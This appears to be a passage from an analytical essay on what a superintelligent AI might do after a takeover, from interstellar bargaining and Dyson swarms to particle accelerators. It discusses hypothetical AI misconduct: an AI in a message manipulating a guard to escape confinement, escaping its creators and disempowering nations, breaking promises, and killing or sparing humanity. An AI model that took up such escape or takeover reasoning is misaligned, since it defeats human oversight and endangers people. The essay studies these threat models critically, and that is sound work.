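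Hippke and Learned then imagine a message that contains an AI, which introduces itself as a friend with a library to share. The receivers run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity, which seems a fair trade. Later it talks at night to a guard whose daughter is dying. News of the AI gets out, and some people on Earth begin to demand its release.

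Hippke and Learned argue that if the chance of escape is above zero in every period, the AI will eventually get out. If the chance were 1% a year, the AI would have a 37% chance of still being inside after a century and a 5% chance after three. The argument assumes that the yearly risk doesn't keep falling and that nobody ends the experiment. Hippke and Learned don't estimate the risk, but they think it is very small and the possible benefit very large, so they "strongly encourage" people to read any message that arrives. Their argument rules out certainty that reading a message is safe, but people routinely take risks without such certainty. Their conclusion is therefore reasonable, though it rests on a guess about who sends messages.

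A superintelligence would be harder to trick with a malicious message than a tired human guard, because it could study the message for as long as it liked without running the instructions in it. But a young AI might be about as vulnerable to a much older one as humans would be. The easiest targets would be civilizations that have computers but no superintelligence. Humans have been at that stage for about eighty years, and it may not last much longer. A sender trying to reach a species during such a short period would have to keep transmitting for billions of years, and might still find nobody at that stage.

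### Bargaining across a billion light-years

Suppose two superintelligences start expanding at the same moment from planets a billion light-years apart, each at half the speed of light. If one sends an offer on the first day, it takes a billion years to reach the other's home planet, and the answer takes another billion to come back. The two frontiers meet halfway after one billion years, so the superintelligences will have been neighbors for a billion years by the time the answer arrives.

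The same thing happens at any distance if both expand at more than a quarter of the speed of light. At speed v, frontiers that start a distance d apart meet after d/2v, while an answer takes 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. (The expansion of the universe changes the exact times, and it means that a galaxy now more than about 8 billion light-years away could never get an answer back to us.)

The outposts at the frontier would therefore have to do the negotiating, since in this example they would need a billion years to ask headquarters for instructions and get a reply. An AI would have to give its outposts full authority before they left, which is a strong reason to make sure that distant copies keep its final goals. It would also have to settle most of its policy toward other superintelligences in advance.

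*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about enforcement. Neither side could easily check what the other did deep inside its own territory, so agreements might cover only what each could observe at the border. A border treaty seems feasible, but a promise to treat someone well on the home planet would be much harder to verify.

Most of this matters only to an extremely patient AI. One as impatient as an ordinary human would never try to contact other superintelligences. Even an AI that discounted the future by just one part in a million per year would give a meeting 200 million years away only about 10⁻⁸⁷ of the weight it would give one today.

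### Reasons to keep quiet

The best-known argument for silence takes its name from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares civilizations to armed hunters in a forest at night. No hunter can tell whether another is peaceful, or whether the other believes him to be peaceful. A weak civilization may also become a strong one in the time a message takes to reach it. If whoever shoots first wins, a hunter is safest staying hidden and shooting anyone he finds.

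Let q be the chance that a listener attacks, G the gain from a friendly answer and L the loss from an attack. Sending a signal is worthwhile only if (1 − q)G is greater than qL. An AI that has already taken over its planet has a great deal to lose and may have little to learn. If L is 100 times G, q must be below about 1%, and it is hard to see how the AI could be that sure that strangers won't attack.

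The argument is weaker on why anyone would attack. A strike sent across a billion light-years would have to destroy a civilization that had grown for another billion years before the strike arrived, and it might reveal the attacker's position to everyone else. Attacking first makes more sense against a nearby civilization still confined to one star.

Superintelligences might go to war with each other even though both sides could usually have saved something by agreeing on the same division of territory without fighting. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a forum post, explains that an agent chooses its strategy before it knows everything about its opponent, so a strategy that sometimes leads to war can still be the best one available at the time. For example, threatening to fight over a border might usually work but occasionally start a disastrous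 war.

Our failure to detect alien civilizations isn't much evidence for the dark forest hypothesis, which says that they are all hiding from each other. Sandberg and colleagues note that such theories need the concealment to be extremely reliable. If there were thousands of civilizations and 1% of them were careless, we might well have noticed one.

Earth's atmosphere has also contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and a good enough telescope could detect it from another star and perhaps from much farther away. The AI could therefore hide only recent events on Earth by keeping quiet.

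An expanding AI would have trouble hiding from other superintelligences. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light, has to release the same energy as heat, so the star dims in visible light and brightens in infrared. Human astronomers can already look for this. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. An older superintelligence could presumably carry out a far better search.

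An AI with a bounded goal could stay small and hide, but one with an unbounded goal would have to give up most of what it wanted in order to hide well, unless quiet expansion were practical. Its best protection would probably be speed, since the faster it expands, the less warning its neighbors get. In the meantime it could listen without transmitting, which takes few resources and is fairly safe, although if every superintelligence did the same, none would ever hear anything.

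### Cooperation without contact

Superintelligences might also cooperate without exchanging any messages. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) builds on an idea that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If two agents think in the same way about the same problem, they will probably reach the same decision, so an agent that chooses to cooperate can expect that the other has too.

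Suppose each of two distant AIs can do the other a favor that loses the giver 1 unit of value and gains the receiver 10. Let p be the chance that both make the same choice. An AI that gives can expect 10p − 1, because it loses 1 for certain and gains 10 if the other gives too. An AI that refuses can expect 10(1 − p), because it gains 10 only if the other gives. Giving is better when p is above 0.55. If the giver's loss is small enough relative to the receiver's gain, the AIs' choices need to match only slightly more often than two coin flips would.

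The favors might consist of taking each other's goals into account. For example, an AI here might want to find primes, while another, far beyond the horizon, wants to leave as many stars as possible untouched. The AI here might spare some stars it would gain little by reaching, and the other might run a few computers to search for primes. Neither would find out whether the other had kept its side. The favors wouldn't have to be exchanged between the same two AIs. Each could help whichever AIs it could help with the least effort, expecting others that reason alike to do the same.

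Many decision theorists reject this reasoning. They argue that the AI can't influence the other AI's choice, whether past or future, so refusing leaves it better off by 1 whatever the other chooses. On this view, p is evidence about the other AI but not a reason to give up 1. Philosophers have argued over such cases for decades without settling them, and nobody knows which side a superintelligence would take.

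Even if the AI accepted the theory, it would have to work out how similar the others were to it and what they wanted, without communicating with them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* notes that the theory recommends cooperation only in proportion to that similarity, and that civilizations with very different origins might have little in common. The AI could simulate how other species evolve and what kinds of AI they build, but it could check the simulations only against its own history. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an institute that studies ways to prevent extreme suffering, no longer treats the idea as a priority, though researchers were still publishing on it in 2025, according to the institute's *Overview*.

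### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft by Bostrom (2024), suggests that the most powerful agents in existence may share something like laws. The "cosmic host" is whatever entity or group of entities has preferences that dominate at the largest scale. Bostrom thinks one probably exists, because there are so many ways it could. The universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many advanced civilizations, or there may be many universes. If we live in a simulation, the people running it would count, as would any gods.

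Members of the host might develop norms through contact, as countries do, or by predicting one another's choices, as Oesterheld describes. They could influence even places they can't reach. If the AI here cares about what happens in a region the host controls, the host can base its actions there on what it predicts the AI does here, which gives the AI a selfish reason to behave well. Bostrom also gives moral reasons for going along with others' wishes. For example, a traveler who shares a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open may have reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it.

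Bostrom addresses these arguments mainly to humans, who he thinks should build a superintelligence that will be a "good cosmic citizen". But he expects superintelligences to recognize the reasons for being one themselves. An AI with no interest in morality could still act like one out of self-interest.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* breaks the argument into five assumptions, each dependent on the ones before it. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some useful sense, some of them must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must also give outsiders a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Even if each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be only 17%. The essay also distinguishes a norm from a rule that holds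 only because a stronger party can easily impose it. An AI might obey such a rule out of fear but would have strong reason to look for loopholes.

Bostrom never quite claims that an AI that respected the host would spare humans. One could argue that it would, because the AI is weaker than the host in roughly the way that humans are weaker than the AI, and so would benefit from supporting a norm that the strong leave the weak alone. But the host might care about something else entirely. Bostrom mentions the possibility that it consists mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control and all ended up with much the same goal. Such a host might be glad to see another AI do the same.

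*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humans manage to build a superintelligence that shares their values, their descendants should run many convincing simulations of civilizations about to build a superintelligence. If an AI takes over inside a simulation and commits itself to leaving people alone on Earth for at least a billion years, the descendants give it ten real planets. If it harms people, the most they give it is a server to run on.

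An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet in the real world but gains ten in a simulation. Even an AI that wants only paperclips should accept this trade if it thinks it has more than a one in eleven chance of being in such a simulation. It would have to commit early, before it became intelligent enough to find out whether it was in one. Matolcsi expects an AI with a bounded goal to be easier to persuade, because it has little use for one more planet and a lot to lose if somebody turns it off.

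The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had already argued against several versions of this hope in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He says people misread theories like Oesterheld's when they conclude that superintelligences will be friendly to everyone. An agent that follows such a theory cooperates only when its choice is connected to the other agent's choice and cooperating gets it more of what it wants. It would therefore cheat an opponent that cooperates no matter what, such as a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

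On this view, an AI that promises humans something in return for its release gains nothing by keeping the promise. Humans can't read its mind well enough to tell whether it will keep its word, so they would probably release it either way. People who could read an AI's mind that well could probably build a friendly one and wouldn't need the bargain. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that nobody can punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

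Soares also doubts that simulations would fool an AI. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation that people on Earth could run, and an AI could test for this by solving problems that need a lot of computation. Even if the AI suspected a simulation, it would have no particular reason to think that the simulators wanted it to be kind, since they might instead reward it for filling the universe with corkscrews.

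Matolcsi accepts much of this but thinks it doesn't address his proposal. He argues that descendants with the resources of many galaxies could build far better simulations than we can, and would have an unusually strong reason to simulate this period in particular. He also quotes Soares's answers to a similar idea in the comments on the earlier post, where Soares suggests that our success or failure may already be nearly settled. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, its chance is about one in 4 × 10²², and the survivors couldn't offer an AI that wanted only paperclips enough to get back even a single star. Soares also thinks the survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that he doesn't believe the odds are anywhere near that bad, and that he personally would make the trade.

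Soares seems right that humans have nothing to bargain with after a takeover, and that no theory of decision-making will make an AI kind. These points don't refute Matolcsi's argument, because the reward would come from someone other than humans and the AI would have to give up very little. But whether the AI puts the chance above 9% depends on what it believes about simulators nobody has met, including any who would reward the opposite behavior, and there is no good way to estimate that.

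Soares does allow for one kind of trade. An AI might scan human brains before killing everyone and keep the scans in case it later met aliens who would buy them. The aliens might then give the scanned people somewhere to live. Soares attributes this outcome entirely to the aliens' kindness, and thinks there is a good chance they wouldn't be kind. The memory bank at the end of *AI 2027*, which holds genomes and brain scans, is the sort of thing an AI could sell them. By Hanson and colleagues' estimates, the AI probably wouldn't meet aliens for at least a few hundred million years.

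## Defending the solar system and building a Dyson sphere

An AI that expects to meet aliens one day might want to be armed. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that nearly any powerful AI would arm itself. They add military strength to the usual list of instrumental goals and define it broadly as the means to kill an opponent or change its will without negotiating, which includes targeted computer viruses as well as missiles.

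Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that has to exist for a long time, or whose goals cover the whole Earth, must be able to defeat rivals, because others will want the planet for something else. This holds for a kind AI too, because it couldn't protect people from a stronger, cruel AI. Even an AI that doesn't try to maximize anything would have to act for a while as if it were maximizing its chance of winning, or it would lose to an AI that did. They compare this to civilians putting on uniforms in wartime.

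They list five kinds of enemy, and takeover changes the AI's position toward each:

| Enemy | What the AI has to do | After takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Its owners or creators | Escape before they turn it off | They can't correct it any more |
| Nation states | Take away their power, including nuclear weapons | They can't stop it any more |
| Other teams building AIs | Keep them from finishing | It has to keep anyone from starting again |
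| Other AIs | Defeat them or come to terms | None are left on Earth |
| Hypothetical enemies | Prepare for later rivals and alien AIs | They are as possible as before |

Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that if a thousand teams each built an AI at random times during one year, the second AI would typically appear about eight hours after the first. An AI that put off arming might therefore lose within a day. The argument for arming depends largely on this urgency. After a takeover, the race is over and the AI has time to think about what it needs.

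Turchin and Denkenberger still suspect that the superintelligence might never disarm. One reason is that organizations tend to use the tools they already have, and arms makers lobby for more arms. They cite the Soviet Union, which spent heavily on its military at the expense of the workers it was supposed to serve. But the Soviet Union faced a powerful rival to the end. The United States, which outlasted its rival, roughly halved the share of its economy that it spent on defense between the mid-1980s and 2000. A superintelligence that guards its final goals carefully ought to be able to cut its defenses at least as much.

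Alien AIs are a better reason to stay armed. If another civilization exists and the two go to war, the side that has prepared better will win. However, if Hanson and colleagues are right, the first meeting is probably hundreds of millions of years away, and no missile built this century would still work by then. Preparing for such a distant war mostly means learning physics and gathering resources, which the AI would want for most other purposes anyway.

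A superintelligence's own copies might be a more immediate threat than aliens. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that some of the AIs it sends to run distant outposts might mutate and come back as enemies, which would call for a second layer of defense at home. Expanding creates this risk, so an AI that fears rebellion has a reason to stay small, even if fear of aliens gives it a reason to grow. A superintelligence could presumably copy its goals without errors, but two copies that had spent ten thousand years apart might still disagree about what those goals required.

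### Dyson's proposal

Growth needs energy, and nearly all the energy in the solar system comes from the Sun. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), a one-page paper, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that advanced civilizations would end up using all the light of their stars. Astronomers had just begun listening for radio signals from other civilizations, and Dyson proposed that they also look for waste heat, which would escape even from a civilization that wasn't transmitting.

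Dyson used our solar system as his model. An industry that grows by 1% a year becomes a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years. Jupiter could supply the material, although pulling it apart would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would make a layer two to three meters thick. The outside would be at 200 to 300 kelvin (about −73 to 27°C) and would glow in the infrared at a wavelength of about 10 microns.

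Dyson's paper used the words "spherical shell", and readers objected. As *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recounts, Dyson replied in *Science* that he had been thinking of a swarm of collectors in separate orbits. Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever happened to Dyson spheres* quotes him calling a solid shell or ring around a star "mechanically impossible".

A shell that doesn't orbit has to hold itself up against the star's gravity, like a dome. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, an iron shell would be under a pressure of about 3.5 × 10¹² pascals, more than a thousand times what the strongest steels can take. Making it thicker wouldn't help, because the extra weight cancels the extra strength. A small knock would also send the shell drifting until it hit the star, because the gravitational pulls between a star and a uniform shell cancel out wherever the star is inside it. The collectors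 in a swarm have neither problem, because each one orbits the star. The rings of satellites at the end of *AI 2027* would be an early stage of such a swarm.

Dyson himself called the Dyson sphere "a little joke" in a 2008 interview, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

### Taking Mercury apart

Mercury would be a much easier source of material than Jupiter. It is small, has almost no atmosphere and gets about seven times as much sunlight per square meter as the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put the energy needed to pull it apart against its own gravity at 1.80 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun's full output would supply that in:

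1.8 × 10³⁰ J ÷ 3.8 × 10²⁶ W ≈ 4,700 seconds

That is as much energy as the Sun emits in 79 minutes. The AI couldn't capture the Sun's whole output until the swarm was finished, so it would have to start small and use the power from its first collectors to build more.

Armstrong and Sandberg begin with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up rock, make collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The new collectors then beam power back for more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, half of the material is good for making collectors, and turning rock into working collectors takes five years.

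A square kilometer at Mercury's distance receives about 9 billion watts. On these assumptions, 300 million watts go into lifting material off the planet. Lifting takes nine megajoules per kilogram, so this power raises 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tons in five years. Half of that material, at just under 4 kilograms per square meter, makes about 670 square kilometers of new collectors. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would cover 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometers, and six rounds of growth by a factor of 670 would exceed that.

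Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Growing from one square kilometer to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so the area would double every seven months on average. Even if the processing took fifty years instead of five, the whole job would still take only two or three centuries.

Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about cooling Mercury's core, but heat at the surface looks like a serious problem too. Suppose the work released only as much heat as the energy it took to lift the material. With most of the lifting squeezed into four years, the ground would have to be at more than 7,000 kelvin to radiate that heat away, which is hotter than the Sun's surface at about 5,800. To keep the ground at 1,000 kelvin, the AI would have to spread the work over roughly 13,000 years, or 130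 years if it could cut the waste heat to a hundredth of that amount. It might also build huge radiators or send the heat away with the launched material. A few decades therefore looks optimistic, but a few centuries seems quite possible for a superintelligence, and that's a short time for an AI planning to search for primes until the stars go out.

### Keeping the swarm in order

A finished swarm needs constant steering. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, worked out what happens to one without it. If the collectors follow random orbits in a thick shell, the average time before one of them hits another is roughly

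t ≈ T / 2πF

where T is the time one orbit takes and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, T is a year and F is 1, so t is about two months. But each crash turns two collectors into a spray of fragments, which travel fast enough to destroy other collectors, so most of them wouldn't last that long. Lacki estimates that the chain reaction could grind the swarm down in a little over two days.

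The AI could prevent this for a while by arranging the collectors in belts that never cross. But the planets' gravity would slowly tilt and stretch the orbits, and light pressure would push the collectors around. Lacki finds that orbits could begin to cross within millions of years. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that an abandoned swarm on random orbits would destroy itself at once. None of this rules out a maintained swarm, but the AI would have to maintain it for as long as it wanted to keep it.

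Solar cells also work badly when hot, so Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, puts the swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Given the material available in the solar system, Peters proposes a partial Dyson sphere made from 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, which is less than in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan but still around 800 billion times as much power as humanity uses today.

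### How much it would defend

A Dyson swarm would be a poor shield. It surrounds the star, so any planet outside it is exposed, and Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would most likely be metal films about a thousandth of a millimeter thick on a light frame. An attacker might send something like the interstellar probes they also propose. One kind weighs 5 kilograms at launch, most of it fuel for braking, and travels at 99% of the speed of light. If it didn't brake, it would hit with the energy of about 650 megatons of TNT, 13 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded. If it came from the nearest star, it would arrive about two weeks after the light from its launch.

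The swarm might even be a weak point. An attacker could start Lacki's chain reaction by disabling the steering or scattering enough gravel among the collectors, without having to destroy them one by one. The waste heat would also reveal the AI's position, which matters if it has reason to hide.

A swarm does provide power, and *The Search for Technosignatures* mentions speculation about using it to drive directed-energy weapons. Suppose the AI sent 1% of the Sun's output through a transmitter 1,000 kilometers wide, as light with a wavelength of one micron. If the optics were perfect, the beam would be only about ten kilometers across at a distance of one light-year, and roughly 35 trillion times as bright as sunlight on Earth. Hitting a target at that distance would be hard, because the AI would see it as it was a year ago and the beam would take another year to arrive. In those two years,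 a ship that had changed its sideways speed by one meter per second would have moved 63,000 kilometers from where the AI expected it.

Probes seem a better use of the power. Armstrong and Sandberg would send forty of the 5-kilogram probes to each galaxy so that at least one arrives, and they assume that half of the launch energy is wasted. The Sun gives off enough energy to launch all forty in less than a millionth of a second. An AI with a complete swarm could therefore spread to a vast number of galaxies without noticeably reducing its power for anything else, and being in many places is probably the best protection.

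An AI that cared only about surviving wouldn't need the Sun's whole output. It could keep small, cold copies of itself far apart, some buried in asteroids, and run them on very little power. If it built a complete Dyson sphere anyway, it would most likely have some other use for the energy, such as computing. An AI that wanted to find primes would build much the same thing, and an astronomer looking at the finished swarm from outside couldn't tell which AI had built it.

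### What astronomers have found

Astronomers have been looking for the heat of such swarms for decades, a search Carrigan (2008) calls "cosmic archaeology". The best-known recent attempt is Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2024 the project picked out seven candidates from about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years. All seven were red dwarfs, which are small, faint stars, and they seemed to give off more infrared than expected. The excess was consistent with a partial swarm at 100 to 275 kelvin catching 7% to 17% of each star's light.

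Young stars often have warm dust around them, which can produce the same excess. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the seven stars and three similar ones, and found that they were ordinary, mature red dwarfs. This made the excess harder to explain, at least if it came from the stars.

Much of the infrared light attributed to the seven Dyson sphere candidates seems to come from elsewhere. The space telescope WISE measured it, and WISE's images are so blurred that a star and a distant galaxy behind it can look like one object. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Ren, Garrett and Siemion reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Their sharper radio images, published in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025),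 showed that the source near G was a feeding black hole in a galaxy far behind the star.

*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then checked the other nine stars against old survey images. It found strong signs of a background object for B and C, suggestive signs for A and marginal signs for four others. It found nothing obvious for candidates D and I.

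In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. Both stars have a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond away in the sky, and the extra infrared came from the galaxies. D had passed the archival check, so passing it does not rule out a galaxy, which weakens the case for candidate I.

The original estimate of how often this would happen had a mistake. The chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star was about 1 in 80,000. The 2024 estimate used only the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three false alarms. But some of those stars may have been detectable only because a galaxy was adding its light. Using all 5 million stars instead gives 60. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, because many of those galaxies would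 also show up in visible light and the search would have rejected them. They think faint dusty galaxies could well explain all seven candidates, although they haven't counted how many such galaxies there are.

There is no good evidence of a Dyson sphere anywhere. We can infer very little from this about whether a superintelligence would build one, because we would also find none if there were no superintelligences nearby.

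### Sparing the Earth its sunlight

The Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Whether the Earth keeps that light depends partly on where the AI puts the swarm. A swarm outside the Earth's orbit wouldn't block any sunlight but would send heat back inward. Peters calculates that the partial swarm would warm the Earth by less than 3 kelvin. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete one would warm it by 140 kelvin.

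A swarm at Mercury's distance would leave the Earth in the dark. The planet might not freeze solid, because the collectors have to give off the energy they use as heat. If the AI used all of the energy at the swarm, the Earth would receive roughly as many watts as it does now, but as infrared, and its average temperature might stay near the freezing point of water. Plants would still die, since they can't live on infrared. If the AI beamed much of the energy elsewhere, the Earth would get even colder.

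In a 2024 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the common argument that an AI would leave Earth its tiny share of sunlight because the Sun is so big. He compared the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who was worth about $170 billion. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it. Someone who wanted to help would give up that little, but a truly indifferent AI would get nothing in return and has other uses for the energy.

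The equivalent cost to Arnault might also be much higher than $77. The Sun isn't a point, so to give the Earth a full view of it, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a window about 860,000 kilometers wide. Collectors would have to turn edge-on whenever they passed through it. The light coming through would total about 14 parts in a million of the Sun's output, 30,000 times what the Earth receives, and most of it would miss the Earth. For Arnault, the same share would be more than $2 million. The AI could avoid most of this loss by putting extra collectors farther out to catch the stray light, or by closing the window and lighting the Earth with lamps. Any of these options would still use only a small share of the AI's resources, but they take some planning, so the Earth wouldn't keep its sunlight by default.

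In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two more reasons why an indifferent AI wouldn't leave people alone. It could burn the plants and animals for fuel as well as take the sunlight. And people who have built one superintelligence might build another, so getting rid of them could be easier than watching them forever.

Trade with people wouldn't help much either. An equal share of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would be about 21 megawatts per person. To get that much power through trade, a person would have to offer the AI something more valuable to it than what it could do with the 21 megawatts itself. Soares expects that a sufficiently capable AI would rather take people apart and build a better trading partner from their atoms.

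In a comment replying to Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly because it could expand perhaps a month sooner if it didn't have to keep the Earth livable. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough for the AI to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people readily spend far more than that on preserving nature, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano also thinks the AI might spare people as part of a bargain with distant civilizations or with whoever might be simulating it.

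Christiano puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%, but most of that comes from other causes. AIs at war with each other might need to grab resources fast, and a fairly weak AI might find it hard to win without killing people. An AI might also dislike humans or want the Earth in particular for a datacenter. Once an AI has no rivals left, the reasons related to fighting largely disappear, so the 50% estimate would somewhat overstate the danger to people who survived the takeover itself.

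Another commenter first put the chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people at 50% and later lowered it to about 20%. These are guesses, but they show that people who take the danger seriously disagree widely on this point.

Soares and Christiano disagree more about what the AI would want than about the arithmetic. Soares is writing about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all, and so wouldn't make even a tiny sacrifice to spare them. Christiano finds it hard to be confident that any real AI would be like that, because minds acquire their preferences in messy ways. His doubt seems reasonable, since complete indifference is a very specific result to expect from a messy process.

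But Soares makes a good point that an AI could care slightly about something like humans without sparing them. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care in this way. It would then look for whatever best satisfied that preference, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to suit their taste. The office creatures in *AI 2027* would be an example, and an AI that wanted them could keep them under lamps instead of sunlight.

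## Exploring physics with particle accelerators

Physics research could use almost any amount of the power a Dyson swarm would supply. The colliders in *AI 2027* stand on the Earth's surface, but an AI that controlled the whole solar system could build much larger ones. It might want them because it values knowledge for its own sake, hopes to invent something, or wants to know what could destroy it.

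The AI's motive would affect what it built. An AI that wanted only to know the laws of nature would have a reason to keep experimenting as long as there was anything left to find. An AI that wanted prime numbers would stop when further discoveries seemed unlikely to improve its computers. An AI that was mainly worried about dangers might need only a few very precise measurements, and it might want to prevent anyone from ever switching on the most powerful machines.

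### Why higher energies need larger rings

A ring accelerator speeds up charged particles with electric fields and bends their path with magnets, so they pass through the same electric fields again and again. In the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, protons circle the ring about 11,000 times a second. Two beams travel in opposite directions and collide, and some of their energy turns into new particles. With more energy, physicists can create heavier particles and study smaller distances.

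Particles with more momentum are harder to turn. For a proton on a circular path,

p = 0.3 B r

where p is the momentum in GeV/c, B is the magnetic field in tesla and r is the radius in meters. A GeV is a billion electron-volts, slightly more than the energy in the mass of a proton at rest. Close to the speed of light, a proton with a momentum of 1,000 GeV/c has an energy of about 1,000 GeV, or 1 TeV.

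The LHC's magnets have a field of 8.33 tesla and bend protons along arcs with a radius of 2,804 meters. Multiplying the field by the radius and by 0.3 gives the protons' design energy, about 7,000 GeV. (The tunnel is 27 kilometers around, longer than a circle of that radius, because it also has straight sections for detectors and other equipment.) An AI that wanted higher-energy protons could use stronger magnets, but those are hard to build, so it would mostly need a larger ring.

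| Ring | Radius | Field | Energy per proton |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 2.8 km | 8.33 tesla | 7 TeV |
| Around the Earth's equator | 6,378 km | 10 tesla | 19,000 TeV |
| At the Earth's distance from the Sun | 150 million km | 10 tesla | 450 million TeV |
| At the Planck energy | 430 light-years | 10 tesla | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ TeV |

These rings wouldn't take much matter. The LHC's main magnets weigh about 1.6 tons per meter of tunnel. At that weight, the ring around the Sun would have the mass of an asteroid 10 kilometers wide, and the largest ring in the table would have about half the mass of the Moon. The AI would have to dig through far more rock than that to get enough niobium for the superconductors, but it wouldn't need to take the Earth apart.

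Energy losses are a bigger problem. A charged particle gives off light whenever its path bends. At a given radius, the loss per lap grows with the fourth power of the particle's energy and shrinks with the fourth power of its mass, which is why the LHC uses protons. An earlier machine in the same tunnel used electrons, which are 1,836 times lighter. At just over 100 GeV, they lost about 3% of their energy on every lap, compared with about a billionth for a proton in the LHC.

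On the ring around the equator, a proton would lose just under 1% of its energy per lap, which the AI could replace. On the ring around the Sun, it would lose half its energy in the first 200 kilometers of a 940-million-kilometer lap. If the AI lined that whole ring with accelerating cavities as good as today's best superconducting ones, which supply about 30 million volts per meter, it could keep protons at about 5 million TeV, roughly a hundredth of the energy in the table. Beyond that point, each tenfold increase in energy would require a ring with a hundred times the radius.

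Human plans are much more modest. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, hopes to build the Future Circular Collider, a ring 91 kilometers around. It would collide electrons with their antiparticles from the late 2040s, and protons at a combined energy of about 85 TeV from the 2070s, about six times the LHC's design energy. Some physicists would rather build a collider for muons, which are 207 times as heavy as electrons and so lose much less energy as they circle, but a muon at rest lasts only about two millionths of a second.

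### Reaching the Planck energy

Physicists expect gravity and quantum theory to merge at the Planck energy, 1.22 × 10²⁸ electron-volts. Lacki (2015) suggests in *SETI at Planck Energy* that curiosity about physics at this scale might lead aliens to build accelerators as large as a galaxy. The Large Hadron Collider has found no sign of the new particles that various theories predicted. Some physicists fear a "nightmare scenario" in which no accelerator would find anything new until it reached the Planck energy.

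One lap of the ring, which has a radius of 430 light-years, would take 2,700 years. A 10-tesla field that filled a ball of that radius would contain enough energy to collapse into a black hole, so the AI would have to confine the field to a thin tube, which Lacki thinks might be unstable. Energy loss from radiation is a bigger problem. With today's best cavities, the ring would need a radius of about 100 trillion light-years to make up for the losses, some 2,000 times the distance to the edge of the observable universe.

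A straight accelerator avoids most of these losses, but each section can push a particle only once. At 30 million volts per meter, it would have to be 43,000 light-years long, and a pair aimed at each other would nearly span the Milky Way. Plasma accelerators have reached fields about a thousand times as strong over short distances, so a superintelligence could probably build a much shorter one. But even a perfect design would have to be at least about 9 million kilometers long, because the stronger electric field needed in a shorter one would start turning empty space into electrons and positrons.

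Lacki also discusses an argument that the laws of physics forbid any accelerator from reaching the Planck energy. The argument assumes that large amounts of matter can't move at very close to the speed of light, but gamma-ray bursts seem to show that they can. An AI might therefore avoid some of the limits by putting the whole accelerator in a flow of matter moving that fast, although nobody knows how to build one there.

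Only about one in 10⁴¹ proton collisions at this energy would reveal anything about Planck-scale physics, and the energy put into the others would be wasted. Lacki estimates that one useful collision would require at least roughly 10⁴⁹ joules, about as much as 80,000 Sun-like stars emit over their lifetimes. Collecting that much energy in a million years would take the output of a billion Suns.

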